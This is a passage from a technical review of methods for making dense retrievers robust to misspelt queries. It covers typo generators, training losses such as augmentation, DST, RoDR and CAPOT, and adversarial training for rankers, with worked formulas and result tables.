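where PPL is the perplexity and δ a threshold. With δ = 0.5, they would keep a sentence whose perplexity rose from 80 to 240 and discard one where it rose from 80 to 84. The purpose is to remove generated sentences that aren't errors at all. Applied to queries, this filter would probably keep "flights form paris" and discard "how to wash a coat", which reads as naturally as the original. But perplexity measures how natural a text is, not what it means, so a change from one name to another, rarer one could still pass.

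Numbers need more protection than ordinary words, because almost any change to a number produces another valid number. The Walmart generator skips any word made entirely of digits, so "iPhone 14" can't turn into a different product. Zhuang and Zuccon's length rule would also protect "14", but it would let a swap turn "2024" into "2042". Neither the Walmart rule nor a dictionary check would reliably stop "a52" from becoming "a25", a different phone.

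Protecting names in the same way would be a mistake. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that typos in names tend to do the most harm, so a generator that left names alone would omit the examples the model most needs. Developers can instead misspell names and reject only the results that appear in a list of other names, such as "iraq" for "iran".

### Fitting the generator to real users

The five operations treat every letter and position alike, but people mistype some letters and positions more often than others. To train a spelling corrector, Kuznetsov and Urdiales measured these habits in the search logs of HubSpot, a business software company. They looked for pairs of queries that differed by a single edit and that the same user had entered within ten searches of each other. The presumed correction had to be at least 15 times as popular as the presumed typo and consist of known or very common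 words, while the presumed typo had to contain at least one unknown word. They obtained about 195,000 pairs from 94 million queries.

Substitutions made up 39% of these typos, insertions 33%, deletions 18% and swaps 11%. Zhuang and Zuccon's generator produces 40% substitutions, counting both kinds, and 20% of each of the others, so by this measure it makes too few insertions and too many swaps. The shares are approximate because Kuznetsov and Urdiales discarded pairs such as "jac" and "jack", where the first query may be unfinished. Typos were more common towards the end of a query, and people tended to confuse letters that are close on the keyboard or sound alike. Kuznetsov and Urdiales's generator draws the type of error, its position and the wrong letter from these statistics.

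Such statistics reflect one group of users at one time. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that misspellings change as language does, and that generated training data tends to overrepresent some kinds of error. Walmart's developers added space insertion to the five operations because their customers search for "air tag" when they want an "airtag".

Other languages may need different operations. Czech speakers often leave out accents and other marks when they write informally, and Náplava and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of error. For Chinese, a common approach replaces characters with homophones. *Spelling Error Correction with Soft-Masked BERT* (2020) describes a generator that alters 15% of characters and picks a homophone in 80% of those cases, to match the share its developers report for real errors. Hu and colleagues imitate the typing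 itself. Their program types the correct text up to a chosen word, enters that word's pronunciation or a similar one into Google's input software, and takes one of the wrong words it suggests.

For Arabic, Greek, Russian and Setswana, Kuznetsov and Urdiales assumed that people make the same slips on the same keys as English typists do, and mapped their English typo statistics to each language's keyboard. The resulting correctors fixed 83% to 94% of test typos, but the same method had generated those typos because no real ones were available. The result therefore does not show how closely the generated errors resemble the ones speakers of these languages make.

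More recent research still uses simple noise. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) tests with adjacent-key typos in 10% or 25% of the words. The newer generators QE-RAG and MulTypo come from work on language models.

### Whether realistic noise trains better

Kuznetsov and Urdiales trained one version of a model on realistic typos and another on typos in which every type, position and letter was equally likely. The realistic version corrected 56.8% of the HubSpot typos and the uniform version 43.7%. This gap overstates the general benefit, because the realistic typos were generated using statistics from those same HubSpot typos. When they trained both versions on books and tested them on three public lists of English misspellings, the advantage was only 2 to 4 percentage points. The realistic versions also changed slightly more words that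 were already correct.

Namysl and colleagues compared training noise at several levels of realism for a model that finds names in news text. For the most realistic noise, they turned 10 million sentences into images, had text-recognition software read them, and trained a second model to reproduce the software's errors. The scores below are F1 multiplied by 100, where F1 combines missed names and false alarms. The scanned text is one of their four scanned test sets.

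| Noise in training | Scanned text | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| Uniform | 88.0 | 90.8 |
| Measured rates of letter confusion | 88.6 | 90.8 |
| Errors from the trained generator | 89.4 | 90.9 |

Uniform noise accounted for about 70% of the total gain on scanned text. Realistic scanning errors added a little more on the same kind of error and almost nothing on human misspellings. An earlier paper from the same group, *NAT* (2020), found no advantage in matching the noise to the letter confusions in the test data.

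Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on simple synthetic noise made a translation model better at handling human misspellings. They left 60% of words clean and gave each of four random operations (insertion, deletion, substitution and swap) a 10% chance. They tested translation from German on text with as many recorded human misspellings as possible. Training with the noise raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 12.5 to 23.3 on this text and lowered it from 34.2 to 33.5 on clean text. Earlier, Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, had found that simple synthetic noise did not prepare a model for human errors. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to deletions and insertions, which the earlier experiments lacked. Leaving deletions out of the training noise lowered their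 score on misspelt text by 8.4 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by only 0.3. Their model read words letter by letter, so the ranking of the operations may differ for BERT.

The clearest comparison for dense retrievers is in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, where training with typos made a retriever more robust to speech errors, but training with speech errors helped more. A retriever trained on clean MS MARCO questions had an MRR@10 of 0.121 on questions with generated speech errors, compared with 0.130 after training with typos and 0.184 after training with speech errors. The researchers also had four people with French, Greek, Indian and Russian accents read out 700 Natural Questions. The top five passages contained an answer for 16.6% of these questions after clean training, 24.8% after training with typos and 30.0% after training with speech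 errors, even though the training errors came from a synthetic American voice.

Typing errors are probably an easier case, since random letter changes already resemble them. Walmart's developers found that recall, the share of matching products that appear in the top 20 results, was 5.8% above the baseline with their typo generator and 2.6% above it without. They did not try a more realistic generator, and none of the other experiments compares uniform and realistic typing errors in a dense retriever. If the difference is only a few points, as it was on the public lists of misspellings, DL-Typo's 60 real queries are too few to detect it.

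## Training a retriever on noisy queries

Once a generator has produced misspelt queries, developers can simply mix them with the clean ones and train as usual. Later methods add loss terms that compare each misspelt query with its clean version. Most experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used BERT encoders trained on MS MARCO.

### Plain augmentation

In 2021 Zhuang and Zuccon used a coin toss to decide whether each training query got a typo. If q is the clean query, q′ its misspelt version and p⁺ the relevant passage, the loss is on average

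L = ½ · CE(q, p⁺) + ½ · CE(q′, p⁺).

CE stands for cross-entropy, another name for the contrastive loss normally used to train dense retrievers. Zhuang and Zuccon used a simpler loss that compares one relevant passage with one irrelevant passage at a time, but later papers on augmentation use cross-entropy.

An example with three passages, the first of which is correct, shows what the misspelt query adds. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of these exponentials, which gives shares that sum to 1.

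| | Passage 1 (correct) | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean query, score | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean query, share | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Misspelt query, score | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Misspelt query, share | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct passage's share, which is 0.17 for the clean query and 1.10 for the misspelt one. Training raises or lowers each score in proportion to the passage's target share minus its current share. The target is 1 for the correct passage and 0 for the others. The differences are +0.67, −0.55 and −0.12 for the misspelt query, and +0.16, −0.11 and −0.04 for the clean one. Training therefore corrects the encoder about four times as strongly on the misspelt query as on the clean one, which the retriever already handles well.

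Augmentation raised the MRR@10 of Zhuang and Zuccon's retriever on misspelt queries from 0.141 to 0.219. The score on clean queries rose from 0.296 to 0.300, which was not a statistically significant change. The gain was about equal for all five kinds of typo, with scores between 0.214 and 0.225. The relevant passage for "sydeny climate", which had been missing from the first 1,000 results, moved up to rank 127, where few users would see it but a re-ranker can now find it.

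Plain augmentation is still in use. *QE-RAG* (2025) presents a benchmark for RAG systems whose users make errors when entering queries, along with a retriever fine-tuned on HotpotQA with 20% of the queries corrupted. It describes the training method as contrastive learning, but the method pairs each corrupted query with the passages for the original query, so it amounts to augmentation with the usual loss.

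### A contrastive loss between queries

Plain augmentation never compares the misspelt query with the clean one directly. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a loss that does:

L_query = −log( exp(sim(q, q′)) / (exp(sim(q, q′)) + Σ exp(sim(q, qⱼ))) ).

Here the qⱼ are unrelated questions. The loss pulls the vectors of "sydney climate" and "sydeny climate" together and pushes the vectors of the unrelated questions away. Without the unrelated questions, the encoder could bring the two versions together by giving every question the same vector.

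Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tried this loss with and without augmentation, weighting each term equally. Their results for typos in random words are below, with results on clean queries in brackets. The last column is the share of questions in Natural Questions for which at least one of the top five passages contained the answer.

| Training | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Natural Questions, top five |
|---|---|---|
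| Clean questions only | 0.151 (0.281) | 49.5% (67.3%) |
| Augmentation | 0.220 (0.283) | 60.7% (66.5%) |
| Query loss | 0.194 (0.290) | 55.5% (66.3%) |
| Augmentation and query loss | 0.228 (0.291) | 62.1% (67.5%) |

On MS MARCO, augmentation closed about 53% of the original gap between clean and misspelt questions, while the query loss closed about 33%. One likely reason is that the query loss is too easy to reduce. The misspelt question only has to be closer to its clean version than a few dozen unrelated questions are. Retrieval is harder because it has to separate the right passage from millions of others, some on the same subject.

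Combining augmentation with the query loss scored best, but only by 0.008 over augmentation alone. Some of that gain may not come from the query loss, because the combined version trains on both the clean and the misspelt question at every step, whereas augmentation alone uses one of them, chosen by coin toss. On Natural Questions the advantage had disappeared by the top 100 passages, where augmentation scored 83.4% and the combination 83.3%.

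### Self-teaching

Two query vectors don't have to be identical to produce the same ranking. Self-teaching, which Zhuang and Zuccon introduced in 2022, therefore compares how the two queries score the passages. It computes the shares Pᵢ(q) and Pᵢ(q′) that the clean and misspelt queries give to each passage, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ Pᵢ(q) · log( Pᵢ(q) / Pᵢ(q′) ).

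Training minimises this loss together with the clean query's cross-entropy. Self-teaching comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Here one model has both roles, so developers don't need to train a teacher first.

For the three passages above, the sum is 0.788 − 0.179 − 0.045, or about 0.56. The target shares are those of the clean query (0.84, 0.11 and 0.04) instead of 1, 0 and 0, so the pushes on the misspelt query's scores are +0.51, −0.43 and −0.08. As with cross-entropy, the correct passage's score goes up and the other two go down.

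Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the correct passage has the whole share, while the divergence falls to zero as soon as the misspelt query gives the same shares as the clean one. Matching the clean query's shares keeps passage 2 ahead of passage 3, which can be useful because passage 2 may be relevant even though nobody has labelled it.

Self-teaching also copies mistakes in the clean query's ranking. If the clean query ranks passage 2 first, the divergence trains the misspelt query to produce the same wrong order, whereas cross-entropy on the misspelt query would still raise passage 1's score. The method therefore depends on cross-entropy on the clean query to get the ranking right.

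### Dual Self-Teaching

Dual Self-Teaching (DST), from *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, adds the reverse task of ranking the queries in the batch by how well they fit a given passage. This pushes apart queries that belong to different passages, so a misspelling of one query is less likely to end up close to another query.

DST has four terms. With the weights its developers settled on, they combine as

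L = 0.25 · CE(query → passages) + 0.25 · CE(passage → queries) + 0.40 · KL(query → passages) + 0.10 · KL(passage → queries).

Both cross-entropy terms use only clean queries, so misspelt queries affect training only through the KL terms. Training holds the clean query's shares fixed in those terms, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the divergence by making the clean results more like the misspelt ones.

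The DST paper retrained the earlier methods under the same settings. Each training query came with one relevant passage and 127 irrelevant ones: seven chosen because they were hard to tell from the relevant passage, and eight from each of the other 15 queries in the batch. The tests used MS MARCO with ten sets of generated typos. The last column shows the share of the original 0.188 gap that each method closed.

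| Training | MRR@10 with typos (clean) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.143 (0.331) | – |
| Augmentation | 0.227 (0.334) | 45% |
| Augmentation and query loss | 0.234 (0.335) | 48% |
| Self-teaching | 0.237 (0.333) | 50% |
| DST | 0.260 (0.336) | 62% |

Augmentation alone gave most of DST's improvement. The comparison also slightly favours DST, which trained on 40 misspelt versions of each query while the other methods trained on one at a time. With a single version, DST scored 0.251, so 0.014 of its lead over self-teaching comes from its loss function and the rest from the extra versions.

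On the 60 real typos in DL-Typo, nDCG@10 was 0.276 after training without noise, 0.398 with augmentation, 0.387 with the query loss added, 0.392 with self-teaching and 0.432 with DST. The query loss and self-teaching showed no advantage over augmentation. DST did better, but its lead on this measure was not statistically significant.

#### Which terms matter

The developers then removed terms from DST one or two at a time:

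| Loss | MRR@10 with typos (clean) |
|---|---|
| All four terms | 0.260 (0.336) |
| Without KL(passage → queries) | 0.257 (0.335) |
| Without CE(passage → queries) | 0.251 (0.337) |
| Without either passage-to-query term | 0.249 (0.336) |
| Without KL(query → passages) | 0.228 (0.326) |
| Without CE(query → passages) | 0.087 (0.114) |
| Without either query-to-passage term | 0.120 (0.158) |

The two passage-to-query terms, which are the "dual" part of the method, together add 0.011. Most of that comes from the cross-entropy term, even though it uses no misspelt queries. This fits the explanation that clean queries need to be further apart to leave room for their misspellings.

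The self-teaching term, KL(query → passages), provides most of DST's robustness to typos. Without it, DST scores about the same as plain augmentation. Removing CE(query → passages) ruins the retriever even on clean queries, because no other term directly trains it to match a query to its passage.

### Several correct queries for one passage

DST's passage-to-query cross-entropy counts only the clean query as correct, even though the misspelt versions call for the same passage. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* counts them all. For an item x with a set X⁺ of correct matches, the loss is

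L = −(1 / |X⁺|) · Σ log( exp(sim(x, x⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, x⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, x⁻))) ),

where the outer sum runs over the correct matches x⁺ and the inner one over the unrelated items x⁻. Suppose a passage scores 3 with its clean query, 1 with a misspelt version and 1 with an unrelated query. The clean query contributes 0.13 and the misspelt one 0.69, so the loss is their average, 0.41. With the usual loss only the 0.13 would count, and training would do little to bring the misspelt query closer to the passage. Each correct query competes only with unrelated queries, so the versions of one query don't push each other away.

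The paper applies this change to three methods. "Dual learning" here means ordinary training plus the passage-to-query cross-entropy, without self-teaching. The scores are MRR@10 on misspelt MS MARCO queries.

| Method | One correct query | Several correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Dual learning | 0.140 | 0.213 |
| Query loss without augmentation | 0.170 | 0.178 |
| DST | 0.259 | 0.261 |

The jump for dual learning is large because the original version used no misspelt queries, so it mainly confirms that training on noise works. For DST, which already compares several versions of each query in its KL terms, the gain in MRR@10 was not significant. Recall at 1,000 improved significantly, from 0.893 to 0.902, and so did nDCG@10 on DL-Typo, from 0.412 to 0.426. Training this way takes more memory because all the versions of every query must fit into the batch together.

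### RoDR: keeping the local ranking

Self-teaching compares the misspelt query with a clean query whose own results are still changing during training. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment*, use a finished retriever as the reference instead. Their method, RoDR, first trains a retriever on clean queries and freezes it. A copy of that retriever then continues training on altered queries, with the loss

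L = CE(q′, p⁺) + KL(query → passages) + 0.2 · KL(passage → queries).

The KL terms compare the copy's results for the altered query with the frozen retriever's results for the clean one. The ranking is called "local" because the comparison covers only the passages and queries in the current batch. To make the ranking more informative, Chen and colleagues replace the irrelevant passages in the training data with ones that the frozen retriever ranks in its top 1,000, which are harder to tell from the relevant passage.

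RoDR trains on queries altered in eight ways, including typos, synonyms, changed verb tenses, extra punctuation and translation into German and back. In one example, replacing "percentage" with "pct" in the query "percentage of people with security clearance" drops the relevant passage from second to fourth place.

On misspelt MS MARCO queries, RoDR raised MRR@10 from 0.155 to 0.250. It also raised the score on clean queries from 0.324 to 0.349, a much larger gain than any other method achieved. A baseline with the same two training stages and number of steps, but without the KL terms or the new irrelevant passages, scored 0.225 on misspelt queries and 0.330 on clean ones.

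Alignment accounts for only about a third of RoDR's gain on altered queries. Averaged over all eight kinds of alteration, the baseline scored 0.282 and RoDR scored 0.304. Without the two KL terms that do the aligning, RoDR still scored 0.297, and it scored 0.343 on clean queries. The rest of the gain probably comes from training with harder irrelevant passages, a well-known way to improve any dense retriever, with or without noise.

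Results were similar on ANTIQUE, using query variations that people had checked. RoDR had a higher nDCG@10 than the plain retriever on both the variations (0.273 against 0.255) and the original questions (0.290 against 0.271). Its drop rate was only slightly lower (5.7% against 6.1%), so on this dataset RoDR improved retrieval overall but barely improved robustness.

RoDR shows that this kind of training can help with changes other than typos. On MS MARCO queries in which a dictionary synonym replaced one word, RoDR's MRR@10 was 0.275, compared with 0.221 for the plain retriever and 0.243 for the two-stage baseline. This matters for newer retrievers, whose performance drops more with synonyms than with typos. Li and colleagues recommend designing training objectives that keep a retriever's results stable when users reword a query.

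### CAPOT: changing only the query encoder

All the methods so far change the passage vectors as well as the query vectors, so the developer has to encode the whole collection again after training. Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, avoid this by starting from a finished retriever and training only its query encoder. The passage encoder and the stored vectors stay as they are. Their method, CAPOT, has two main terms:

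L_c = max(0, ‖f(q) − f(q′)‖² − ‖f(q) − f(q⁻)‖² + ε)

L_a = ‖f(q) − f₀(q)‖².

Here f is the encoder in training, f₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, q⁻ is a random other query and ε is a margin. (L_a omits a constant that appears in the published formula.) The first term trains the encoder to place the misspelt query closer to the clean query than the random query is, and drops to zero once it is closer by more than ε.

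The second term, the anchor, keeps clean queries near their original positions. The stored passage vectors are only useful relative to those positions, so if all the queries drifted together, L_c could be zero while every search returned the wrong passages. Campos and colleagues report that ranking accuracy collapsed without the anchor. They also use a third term, which compares rankings, but it improves results only slightly.

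CAPOT needs little compute because it processes only queries, which are short. On Natural Questions it took one hour, while augmentation took about 50, including a day to rebuild the index. On MS MARCO CAPOT took five hours. It also needs no relevance labels, so developers can use any collection of queries. Using queries from an unrelated web search log raised the share of misspelt TriviaQA questions with an answer in the top 20 passages from 72.7% to 75.6%. Using TriviaQA's own training questions raised it to 76.7%.

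These are the results on all three datasets, with clean scores in brackets:

| Training | Natural Questions, top 20 | TriviaQA, top 20 | MS MARCO, MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.8% (79.7%) | 72.7% (79.4%) | 0.170 (0.324) |
| Augmentation | 75.6% (79.6%) | 73.3% (76.2%) | 0.150 (0.207) |
| CAPOT | 75.5% (77.8%) | 76.7% (78.5%) | 0.227 (0.254) |

On Natural Questions, CAPOT matched augmentation on misspelt queries with a small fraction of the computation. Its higher score on MS MARCO is weak evidence that it works better than augmentation, because the augmented retriever lost more than a third of its score on clean queries. Augmentation caused no such loss in the MS MARCO experiments of Zhuang and Zuccon, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, or the DST paper. In the CAPOT experiments, Campos and colleagues trained on ten kinds of noise, some of which change a query's meaning, as when "capital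 punishment" becomes "majuscule punishment". This may partly explain the loss, but RoDR's baselines also trained on synonyms and translations and lost no accuracy on clean queries.

### What clean queries lose

CAPOT's own loss on clean MS MARCO queries, from 0.324 to 0.254, is harder to dismiss. On MS MARCO, CAPOT raises the score for misspelt queries by 0.057 on average and lowers it for clean ones by 0.070, so it improves the overall average only if more than 55% of queries are misspelt. The break-even point is about 20% on Natural Questions and 18% on TriviaQA. All three are above the 10–15% rate of misspelt queries that Kuznetsov and Urdiales cite for web search.

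Campos and colleagues suggest a possible way around the problem. Because CAPOT leaves the index unchanged, several query encoders can share it, each for a different kind of noise. A system could send clean queries to the original encoder and misspelt ones to the CAPOT version, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart. The paper only proposes this design.

Methods that train the whole retriever rarely reduce its score on clean MS MARCO queries. Apart from the augmentation baseline of Campos and colleagues, the largest fall was from 0.331 to 0.321, in the 2024 test of the query loss without augmentation. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found in 2022 that the same kind of loss raised the score from 0.281 to 0.290, so it probably doesn't consistently reduce performance on clean queries.

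On DL-Typo's corrected queries, MRR fell from 0.873 without noise to 0.833 with DST and 0.806 with augmentation. DST's fall was probably chance. DL-Typo has only 60 queries, so MRR drops by about 0.04 if the top relevant passage slips from first to second place for five of them. DST's mean average precision, which takes all the relevant passages into account, rose slightly from 0.563 to 0.568. When *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* repeated the comparison, DST's clean MRR was higher than the plain retriever's, at 0.868 against 0.850.

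### Choosing a method

The table below shows the change in MRR@10 on MS MARCO relative to the plain retriever in the same experiment. It leaves out the unusual augmentation result of Campos and colleagues. For methods tested in several experiments, it gives the range.

| Method | Misspelt queries | Clean queries | New passage index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.069 to +0.084 | +0.002 to +0.004 | Yes |
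| Augmentation and query loss | +0.077 to +0.091 | +0.004 to +0.010 | Yes |
| Self-teaching | +0.094 | +0.002 | Yes |
| DST | +0.117 to +0.119 | +0.003 to +0.005 | Yes |
| DST with several correct queries | +0.121 | +0.004 | Yes |
| RoDR | +0.095 | +0.025 | Yes |
| CAPOT | +0.057 | −0.070 | No |

A developer can choose among them as follows.

1. Estimate the gain over all queries, misspelt and clean. If 15% of queries contain a typo and the clean score stays the same, augmentation adds about 0.013 to the overall MRR@10 and DST about 0.018. These figures are for BERT, and the large general-purpose retrievers have less to gain.

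2. Check whether rebuilding the passage index is affordable. If it isn't, CAPOT is the tested option, but compare it with the original encoder on clean queries before switching. Another possibility is to freeze the passage encoder and train the query encoder with self-teaching, since the KL term needs only the stored passage vectors. None of the experiments above tried this.

3. If a new index is possible, start with augmentation. It needs only a typo generator and a coin toss, and adds almost no training time. Chen and colleagues needed about ten hours to train on MS MARCO with either clean or altered queries.

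4. If misspelt queries still do much worse than clean ones, move on to DST. It already includes self-teaching, so there is little reason to try that separately. Training took 18 hours with one misspelt version of each query and 31 hours with 40. Counting all the versions as correct is a small further change, if there is enough memory.

5. If the retriever also struggles with synonyms or abbreviations, or if a good retriever already exists, consider a second stage of training like RoDR's. Begin with altered queries and harder irrelevant passages, which probably account for most of its advantage, and add the KL terms only if they improve the results. From scratch, RoDR took about 23 hours, roughly half of it for the first retriever.

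Many of the differences between neighbouring methods are 0.01 or less, and the experiments used different settings. Developers should therefore make the final choice by comparing methods on their own queries, including some with real typos.

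## Choosing the most damaging noise instead of random noise

A typo drawn at random often does little harm. Suppose a query has three words long enough to misspell, and one of them is a name. A typo in the name pushes the relevant passage from first place out of the top ten, but a typo in either of the other words leaves it first. A random typo hits the name a third of the time, so MRR@10 is 0.67, and only a third of the misspelt training copies contain the typo that makes retrieval fail. Adversarial training searches for that typo and uses it every time.

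### Searching for the worst typo

Adversarial training alternates between an inner and an outer step. For a dense retriever, the quantity to minimise is the average over all training pairs of

max CE(q′, p⁺), with q′ in B(q).

Here B(q) is the set of permitted versions of the query q, for instance all versions with one typo. The inner step keeps the encoder's weights fixed and searches B(q) for the version with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. A different version may then have the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated when the query next comes up.

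If each query has only one typo, a program could try every possibility. "Sydney climate" has 726 versions with one letter inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped with its neighbour. If every query had that many, one pass through the 503,000 training queries of MS MARCO would mean encoding about 365 million queries. With a typo in each word, "sydney climate" alone has about 131,000 versions.

A greedy search needs far fewer attempts. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, use one to find the most harmful way to split a question into tokens. The search compares splits that differ slightly from the current one, moves to the one that makes a wrong answer most likely relative to the right one, and repeats. The same procedure would work for typos, added one at a time. It can miss two typos that do harm only together, so it may underestimate the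 worst case.

An adversarial search also makes any flaw in the rules for B(q) more harmful. A random generator rarely turns "boat" into "coat" in "how to wash a boat", but an adversarial search will probably do so if the rules allow it, because a passage about boats is a poor match for a query about coats. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes a translation method, Doubly Adversarial Input, that only permits replacement words to which a language model assigns high probability in that position. This keeps the text natural but would still allow "coat".

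### Changing the vectors instead of the text

Unlike text, the token vectors that the encoder reads can change by any small amount. Calculus then replaces the search. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the input vectors points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the most damaging small step of length ε is

r = ε · g / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Training computes g for the clean query, adds r to its vectors, and minimises the loss on the original and shifted vectors together. This takes roughly one extra pass through the encoder per query, however many typos the query could contain. The survey on misspellings classes this approach as implicit regularisation, because it changes the training objective without adding any new text.

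The shifted vectors usually match no text that a user could type. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, each with one vector, and a small step away from one vector almost never lands on another. A typo makes a much larger change. When "natuee" replaces "nature", three unrelated vectors replace one, and every later token shifts by two positions. An encoder that has learned to ignore small shifts around "nature" hasn't necessarily learned anything about "nat", "ue" and "e". Slightly shifted pixel values still form an image, and Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey gives this difference between text and images as one reason why robustness research on images does not transfer directly to search.

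Gradients can still shorten a search through real typos. If a typo replaces a token with vector a by one with vector b, the loss changes by roughly g · (b − a), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a. A program can rank candidate typos by this estimate and encode only those expected to raise the loss most. The estimate is unreliable when a and b are far apart, and it doesn't directly apply when a typo splits one token into three.

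### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Random and adversarial noise also train a model in different ways. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small random noise to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising steep slopes in its output. The idea is easiest to follow with a single input x, an output y(x) and a target t. Let the noise ξ have mean 0 and variance η². For small noise,

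y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″,

where y′ is the slope and y″ the curvature. Inserting this into the squared error ½(y(x + ξ) − t)² and averaging over the noise gives

½(y − t)² + ½η² · [ y′² + (y − t) · y″ ].

Terms with a single ξ drop out because positive and negative noise cancel. The curvature term nearly vanishes once the network is well trained, since its output then matches the average target. Bishop's printed formula halves this term, which doesn't change the result. This leaves the ordinary error plus the penalty ½η²y′². With many inputs, the penalty sums the squared slopes for all of them.

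Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy with a yes-or-no output. If the model computes y, the probability of "yes", by applying the logistic function to a score, the penalty is proportional to y(1 − y) times the squared slope of the score. The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99. Noise therefore flattens the model's response most on examples where the model is undecided.

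Training on adversarial noise penalises the slope of the loss in its steepest direction. If the gradient of the loss has length 5, the worst step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. In d dimensions, typically only about 1/√d of a random step of the same length points along the gradient, which is 0.036 for a 768-dimensional BERT vector. The random step therefore changes the loss by only about 0.5 × 0.036 = 0.02, and it is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. Over many random steps these changes largely cancel, which leaves only a small penalty like Bishop's.

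*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much noise it takes to change a classifier's decision. In d dimensions, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the worst-case noise to do this, or about 28 times for 768 dimensions. This holds for linear classifiers, and for others if the boundary between their classes is not too curved. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports the same scaling for other kinds of random noise. A model can therefore withstand nearly all random noise of a given size and still fail on a much smaller change in the worst direction.

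Fawzi and colleagues also considered a search restricted to m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. The noise then needs to be √(d/m) times the worst-case size, which is 10 times when the search covers 1% of the dimensions. Even a very limited search is therefore much more damaging than random noise.

Both papers tested their formulas on image classifiers, and the gap is probably much smaller for typos. A short query has only a few words, so random typos often fall in the one that matters. In the three-word example, the probability that at least one of four random typos falls in the name is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. If training repeats each query several times with new random typos, the important word will usually be misspelled at least once without a search for the most damaging typo, though perhaps not at the most harmful letter.

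### Early tests on misspelt queries

Researchers studying ranking models have often called random errors "attacks". In *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe robustness as performance in the worst case, but they "attacked" a query by choosing a random word and making a random edit to one of its inner letters. In a second test they made two such edits, and in a third they added, deleted or replaced a whole word.

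They trained eleven ranking models and used them to re-sort lists of 100 documents for 5,193 MS MARCO queries. These are the scores for five of them, measured by MRR@100, which works like MRR@10 but counts the first 100 results:

| Model | Clean | One typo | Two typos | One word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.261 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.192 |
| LambdaMART (hand-designed features) | 0.271 | 0.235 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
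| DSSM (early neural model) | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| BERT | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.193 |
| ColBERT (compares tokens using BERT) | 0.336 | 0.261 | 0.164 | 0.222 |

BERT and ColBERT lost about half their clean scores when queries had two typos, and LambdaMART scored highest on those queries. Wu and colleagues rate DSSM as the most robust model and credit its input, which consists of short groups of letters instead of words. But letter groups can't explain why DSSM lost only 1% when a whole word changed. DSSM more likely held up because it made little use of the query, which would also fit its low clean score.

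The word changes are a poor test of robustness in any case, because a random replacement often changes what the query asks for.

None of these tests searched for the worst typo, so they measure average damage. The much newer query tests by Li and colleagues also measure average damage, since they used gradients only to construct harmful passages. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas came closer to a worst-case test by putting typos in phrases that the question shared with its relevant passage. Their method needs no search, but it requires knowing the relevant passage, as developers do for training queries.

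### PIAT: adversarial training for re-rankers

In *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained re-rankers on adversarial examples. Their method, PIAT, alters documents and leaves the queries unchanged. It defends against website owners who replace words on a page with synonyms to move it up the search results.

Liu and colleagues split a ranker's total error under attack into two parts:

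robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of documents that the ranker puts in the wrong position without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it ranks correctly but that a permitted change could move to a wrong position. If a ranker misplaces 30 of 100 documents and an attack could move 20 of the other 70 to wrong positions, the natural error is 0.30, the boundary error is 0.20, and the robust error is their sum, 0.50.

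Liu and colleagues can't measure the boundary error directly during training, because nobody has labelled the correct position of every document. They instead use an upper limit, the share of all documents whose position an attack could change, whether or not that position was correct. If an attack could also move 10 of the 30 misplaced documents, the limit would be 0.30. Estimating this limit requires only the ranker's results before and after an attack.

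This leads to a loss with two terms:

L = λ · L_nat + (1 − λ) · L_adv.

L_nat is the usual cross-entropy on clean documents, and L_adv measures how much an attack changes the ranking. The main experiments use λ = 0.5. The attack uses an inner search to replace up to 20 words in a document with the synonyms that raise its score most.

Liu and colleagues tried three versions of L_adv. The first is the KL divergence, as in self-teaching. They consider it too lenient when a single document jumps to the top, so the other two, ListNet and ListMLE, look at the order of the whole list. ListMLE computes the probability of drawing the documents in their original order, where each draw favours high scores:

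P = Π exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ), with k running from j to the end of the list.

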